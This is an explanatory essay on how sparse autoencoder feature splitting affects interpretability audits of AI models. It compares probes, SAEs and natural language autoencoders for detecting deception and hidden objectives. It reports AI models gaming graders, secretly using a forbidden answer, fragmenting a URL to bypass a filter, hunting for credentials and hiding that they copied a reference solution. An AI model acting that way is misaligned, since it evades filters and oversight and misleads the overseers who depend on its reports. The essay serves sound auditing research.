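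A block can also combine unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate straight features in one block of three directions. The penalty on active blocks can encourage this. In the earlier example, two independent straight features give a loss of 11.96σ² in separate blocks but 7.13σ² in a shared one, just as if they formed a circle. A block with several dimensions is therefore not evidence of a continuous feature. Its points may lie along separate lines, or fill the space between them when both features are present. Using blocks of different sizes should help, but training put features into blocks of the wrong size and never moved them.

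In DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, most features were spread over several blocks. Only removing quite a few blocks at once had a clear effect on the model.

### Evidence from language models

Fel and colleagues don't expect block sparsity to suit every model, and they suspect it fits language poorly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tested a closely related method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Its dictionary also selects whole groups of directions, and penalizes groups that use more dimensions than they need. Compared with SAEs, the method had fewer cases where a narrow unit replaced a general one, as the latent for "short" replaced the one for words beginning with S, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

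Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 SAE latents and eight groups in Mistral 7B that respond to the names of months. The twelve dominant latents supplied 28% of the total strength among the 77, while the two dominant groups supplied 67% among the eight. The groups clearly reduced the splitting but did not end it. Inside the strongest group, the averages for the twelve months formed a full ring in calendar order. Because the ring is made of twelve averages, it has the same weakness as the weekday circle.

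Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In most of their tests, moving an activation towards the centre of a region steered the model better than using SAE latents did. But broad subjects such as emotions were still spread across several neighbouring regions, so MFAs also split a broad feature into pieces, though larger ones than SAEs do.

An outside comparison gives a less consistent picture. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They drew random points from each method's representation of a subject, moved the model's activation towards those points while it answered unrelated questions, and had another language model judge the answers. The score runs from 0 to 2. It is high only if the answers are fluent, follow the instruction, mention the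 subject and cover many examples of it. These are some of the scores for days of the week:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| MFA | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Principal components around the mean | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

MFA beat the SAE on three models and failed on Llama. The benchmark used only one region per subject, so an MFA that spreads the days over several regions would score worse. The SAE was also at a disadvantage, because its points lay around zero, while MFA's lay around the centre of a region. Appapogu and colleagues found that the starting point often mattered more than the directions. On Gemma 3 1B, averaged over all subjects, random directions around the subject's mean activation scored 1.39, almost matching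 MFA's 1.40. Random directions did much worse on the larger models.

Principal components did better than both methods, but the researchers had to collect examples of the subject to compute them, so they can't be used to discover an unknown feature. A curve through the averages for the days had the best score on Gemma 3 27B, at 1.93, but on Llama it scored 1.71, worse than the principal components. The benchmark did not include block-sparse featurizers or Ising groups, and it tested the curve only on days, not years.

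*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is the closest test of block-sparse featurizers on language. It compared them with SAEs on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then changed the activation at the object's name to make the robot choose a different object. The robot completed the new task in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and 75% with SAE latents. The interventions used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 latents, but a block has three numbers and a latent has one, so the interventions with blocks could adjust more numbers.

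When the researchers changed image activations instead, the SAE did better. Its latents reproduced 97% of the effect of replacing the activations completely, compared with 85% to 88% for blocks. One latent changed where the robot reached almost as well as one block did (98.2% against 99.7%). The two objects stood at opposite ends of a table, so a single direction may have been enough. A harder test would be to move the target in small steps along a curved path and check whether the robot's hand follows.

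## What splitting means for auditing a model

Someone who audits a model by examining its internals usually wants to know whether a property such as deception is present, how strong it is, whether changing it changes the model's behaviour, and whether the list of the model's features is complete. The model's outputs may not be enough to answer these questions. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

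### A monitor built on ten latents

Suppose an SAE spreads a quantity evenly over ten latents, two of which are active at any value. Each latent then covers 20% of the range. If all values are equally common, a monitor that watches one latent catches 20% of cases, and one that watches all ten catches every case.

Watching more latents also causes more false alarms. If each latent fires wrongly on 0.1% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, at least one of the ten will misfire on 1 − 0.999¹⁰ of them, or about 1%. Here are the results for a million inputs, 100 of which have the property:

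| Alarm rule | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen latent is active | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Any of the ten is active | 100 | about 9,950 |
| At least two of the ten are active | 100 | about 45 |

The last rule's apparent advantage comes from using the overlap between latents, and it depends heavily on their errors being independent. Neighbouring latents on a curve often have similar directions, so the same harmless input may activate both. If all ten always misfired together, both group rules would give about 1,000 false alarms. An auditor therefore has to measure the false alarm rate of the whole group, because the rates of single latents don't determine it.

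The auditor also has to know every latent in the group. Suppose the quantity is circular and two neighbouring latents are missing from the auditor's list. The rule that requires one active latent then misses 10% of the range, and the rule that requires two misses 30%. The missed cases all lie in one stretch, which in practice could easily be the most extreme one, since extreme values are probably rare in the SAE's training data.

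A single latent is even less useful for measuring the property's strength. A moderate activation is consistent with two values, one on each side of the latent's peak. An inactive latent is consistent with the property being absent or with any value in 80% of the range. A readout fitted to all ten latents can recover the value, but only if someone has identified which latents belong to the group, and the methods for regrouping them are unreliable.

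If a continuous quantity is split into ten features, it appears as ten entries in an inventory of the model's features, so the length of the inventory is a poor guide to how much of the model the auditor has covered.

Interventions can mislead too. If the ten latents tile a flat circle, a value halfway between two neighboring latents activates both at a strength of 0.53. Removing one leaves the other, so the activation still indicates a value only 18° away, at about half the original strength. Any given latent is inactive at 80% of values, and removing it there does nothing. An auditor who averages the effect over all values could conclude that the model hardly uses the quantity.

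Splitting therefore weakens negative findings more than positive ones. If a narrow latent activates and the transcript confirms what it suggests, the auditor has found something, whether or not the latent is a fragment. The auditor learns very little from a narrow latent that stays inactive.

### SAEs in audits and detection tests

Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit is one of the best-known successes for SAEs. Anthropic trained a model to game its reward and conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. These teams used SAEs alongside behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

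SAEs have done worse in direct comparisons with other methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and a linear probe could detect harmful requests. The probe was a linear readout trained on whole activations with labelled examples. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training.

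The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected a small set of latents to generalize better, because it should pick up fewer accidental patterns. They still found the latents useful for checking their data. One latent that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. After these and other negative results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

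Even this use of SAEs may have simpler substitutes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data without SAEs and got similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on whole audits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, and raised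 the rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in some cases. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in only 1 of 16 without, because latents related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For models that faked solutions to programming tests, the SAE found a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

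The design of the SAE tool may also have hidden some split features. To reduce noise, Sheshadri and colleagues kept only the tokens at which a language model judged that the active latents had a common theme. Latents for cold and hot weather would probably pass this filter, but the 23 latents that reconstruct Goodfire's rhyme curve probably would not, because their labels seem to have nothing in common. Nobody has measured how often the filter removed useful groups of latents.

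Anthropic has used SAEs on a much larger scale. For Claude Mythos Preview, it chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, according to the model's April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a new model). It periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups.

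In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its task. The transcript shows what the model did, so this positive finding is useful. Using a latent's highest activation in a transcript also reduces the problem of narrow latents. In the ten-latent example, one latent has a 67% chance of being active at least once if the transcript passes through five unrelated values of the quantity, and a 20% chance if the value stays the same throughout. Watching ten independent latents at this threshold would flag nearly 10% of ordinary transcripts instead of 1%, which makes the automatic sorting much more important.

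The same system card contains a negative finding that depends more on coverage. Anthropic told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer, and then used it while hiding that it had. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the query was an accident. This may well be right, and latents related to cheating did become strongly active after the answer appeared. But a mild or early form of an intention to cheat might activate other latents, so the inactivity of these latents during the query is much weaker evidence about the model's intentions than their later activity.

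### Whether splitting caused the failures

Nobody has yet isolated the harm that splitting a continuous feature does in an audit. The failures above have several other possible causes, and there is better evidence for some of those causes.

An SAE can lack a latent for something the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. Smith and colleagues found signs that SAEs for Gemma also miss information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Splitting alone would not explain this loss, because a finely tiled curve is still present in the reconstruction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half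 the gap between the SAE-based probes and the linear probe on the original activations, which also suggests that some relevant latents were missing or poorly trained.

Another cause is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a narrower one does, as happened with the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B. An auditor might find that a general latent for harmful requests is inactive on requests about poison because a poison latent fires instead. The result looks much like splitting, but it can occur without a continuous quantity. Absorption would leave gaps at particular subjects, rather than at particular values as tiling would.

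Smith and colleagues list further explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, and the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. They suspect a mixture of causes. They did not test whether harmful intent is continuous, so the fact that a probe needed about 20 latents isn't evidence of tiling.

The AuditBench results are no clearer. Sheshadri and colleagues say useful tools fail because agents use them too little, get distracted by noisy output or cannot turn evidence into the right hypothesis. Splitting could add to the noise, but so could many other things. The SAE tool also collected activations from only 50 general prompts, so it may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

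AuditBench does include a hidden behaviour well suited to a direct test, in which the model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. A researcher could rate each reply for pep and try to predict the rating from the best single latent, from a group of latents and from a linear probe on whole activations. If splitting is the problem, the single latent should predict well only within one part of the scale, while the group should do nearly as well as the probe. If latents are missing, the group should also fail.

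### Which properties are continuous

Tiling can only affect an audit if the audited property is continuous in the model, and nobody has shown this for most properties that auditors care about. The best candidates are political leaning and the uncertainty of scientific measurements, both of which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. Political leaning is an obvious subject for an audit, but they studied the leaning of texts that the model read, and a model can represent a text's leaning without having that leaning itself.

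The evidence is weaker still for deception, harmful intent, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Auditors often score these properties, but a smoothly varying score doesn't show that the model represents degrees of them. Even a linear probe trained on yes-or-no labels gives a continuous score, which may only reflect how closely an input resembles the probe's training examples. The almost perfect probe for harmful intent shows that the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it doesn't show whether they also order prompts by how harmful they are.

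Anthropic reports that in automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, 7.6% contained such signs, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The ambiguous turns are hard to interpret because they could reflect either moderate suspicion in the model or uncertainty in the grader.

In a better experiment, researchers could give a model the same task with different hints that it is being tested, ranging from none to an explicit statement, and check whether the activations for moderate hints lie between those for the extremes. They would need to look at single activations rather than averages, because a half-convincing test might leave the model in one of two states, as sentences about two possible weekdays mostly did.

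### Probes, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A pragmatic auditor may reply that the choice of unit matters little if other tools can answer the question. A linear probe works on the whole activation, so its output doesn't depend on how an SAE would divide that activation. Anthropic has moved in this direction. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, it trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

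Anthropic then gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts an activation into words. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it was only checking whether the network was reachable, but it split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The NLA's output for this step included the phrase "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". NLAs also helped Anthropic find training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

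These tools have limits too. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect properties that someone has already thought of. If the property is continuous, the examples also have to cover its range. The readouts of Llama 3.2 1B's estimated mean worked only near the values used to train them, and a deception probe trained on blatant lies might similarly miss mild evasions. A probe's name is no more reliable than a latent's label. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 copied from a reference solution in the project's history and didn't tell the user.

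Activation oracles and NLAs can report things the auditor did not list in advance, but it is hard to check how they produce their answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich call such tools opaque and argue that continuous features offer a middle ground because people can inspect them directly. Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate. It says an NLA's description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

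Agreement between tools would help, but they don't always agree. On Claude Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgments based on an earlier version of the NLA method. Words also describe continuous quantities only coarsely, so an NLA's description can leave out a precise value, just as a latent's label can.

The choice of unit matters least when an auditor has a specific question and good examples, because a linear probe is probably the better detector in that case. It matters more when the auditor is looking for unknown problems or wants to explain how the model uses a property. Auditors can still use SAEs to decide where to look, and a narrow latent can serve that purpose just as well as a broad one.

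### What an audit report should state

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. An audit that relies on latents can reduce this risk by reporting how the auditor found them and what they missed.

An audit report should give separate detection rates for mild, moderate and extreme cases, because an average can hide a part of the scale where the latents detect nothing. The auditor should measure these rates on texts that were not used to choose the latents. The report should also give the false alarm rate measured for the whole group of latents under the alarm rule in use. If a property has no known scale, the report should say so and give detection rates for different subjects and situations instead, which would also expose absorption.

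The auditor should compare the best single latent, a readout from the whole group of latents, and a linear probe on the original activations, using the same test cases. If the group does much better than the single latent, the property is spread over several latents. If the probe does much better than the group, the auditor may have missed some latents or the SAE may have lost information. Probing the SAE's reconstruction can help distinguish these two causes. The report should also explain how the auditor found the group, since a group chosen by reading labels may omit latents whose labels are misleading.

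Individual latents may change when the SAE is retrained, so an audit report should state whether the finding holds after retraining. The auditor can train several SAEs with different seeds, use the same procedure to find the relevant group of latents in each, and compare the groups' detection rates. A finding that depends on one latent from one SAE may still be worth following up, but the report should describe it as a lead.

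When intervening on a model, the auditor should change the whole group of latents as well as single ones, start from several values of the property, and test several strengths. Experiments on Claude Mythos Preview show why strength matters. In one case, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic added the direction of an "unsafe and risky code" latent, the model searched less because it refused to continue more often. Subtracting the direction also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued its task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate addition increased the bad behaviour and a larger one reduced it. An auditor who tried only one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the latent does. Anthropic also found that the effects of single latents often changed during post-training, so the audit report should name the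 version of the model tested.

Auditors who treat inactive latents as evidence that a property is absent should report how often those latents activate on known cases of that property in similar situations. For the overly broad database query, this would mean collecting queries, including subtle ones, that a model wrote to find a forbidden answer, and counting how many activated the latents.
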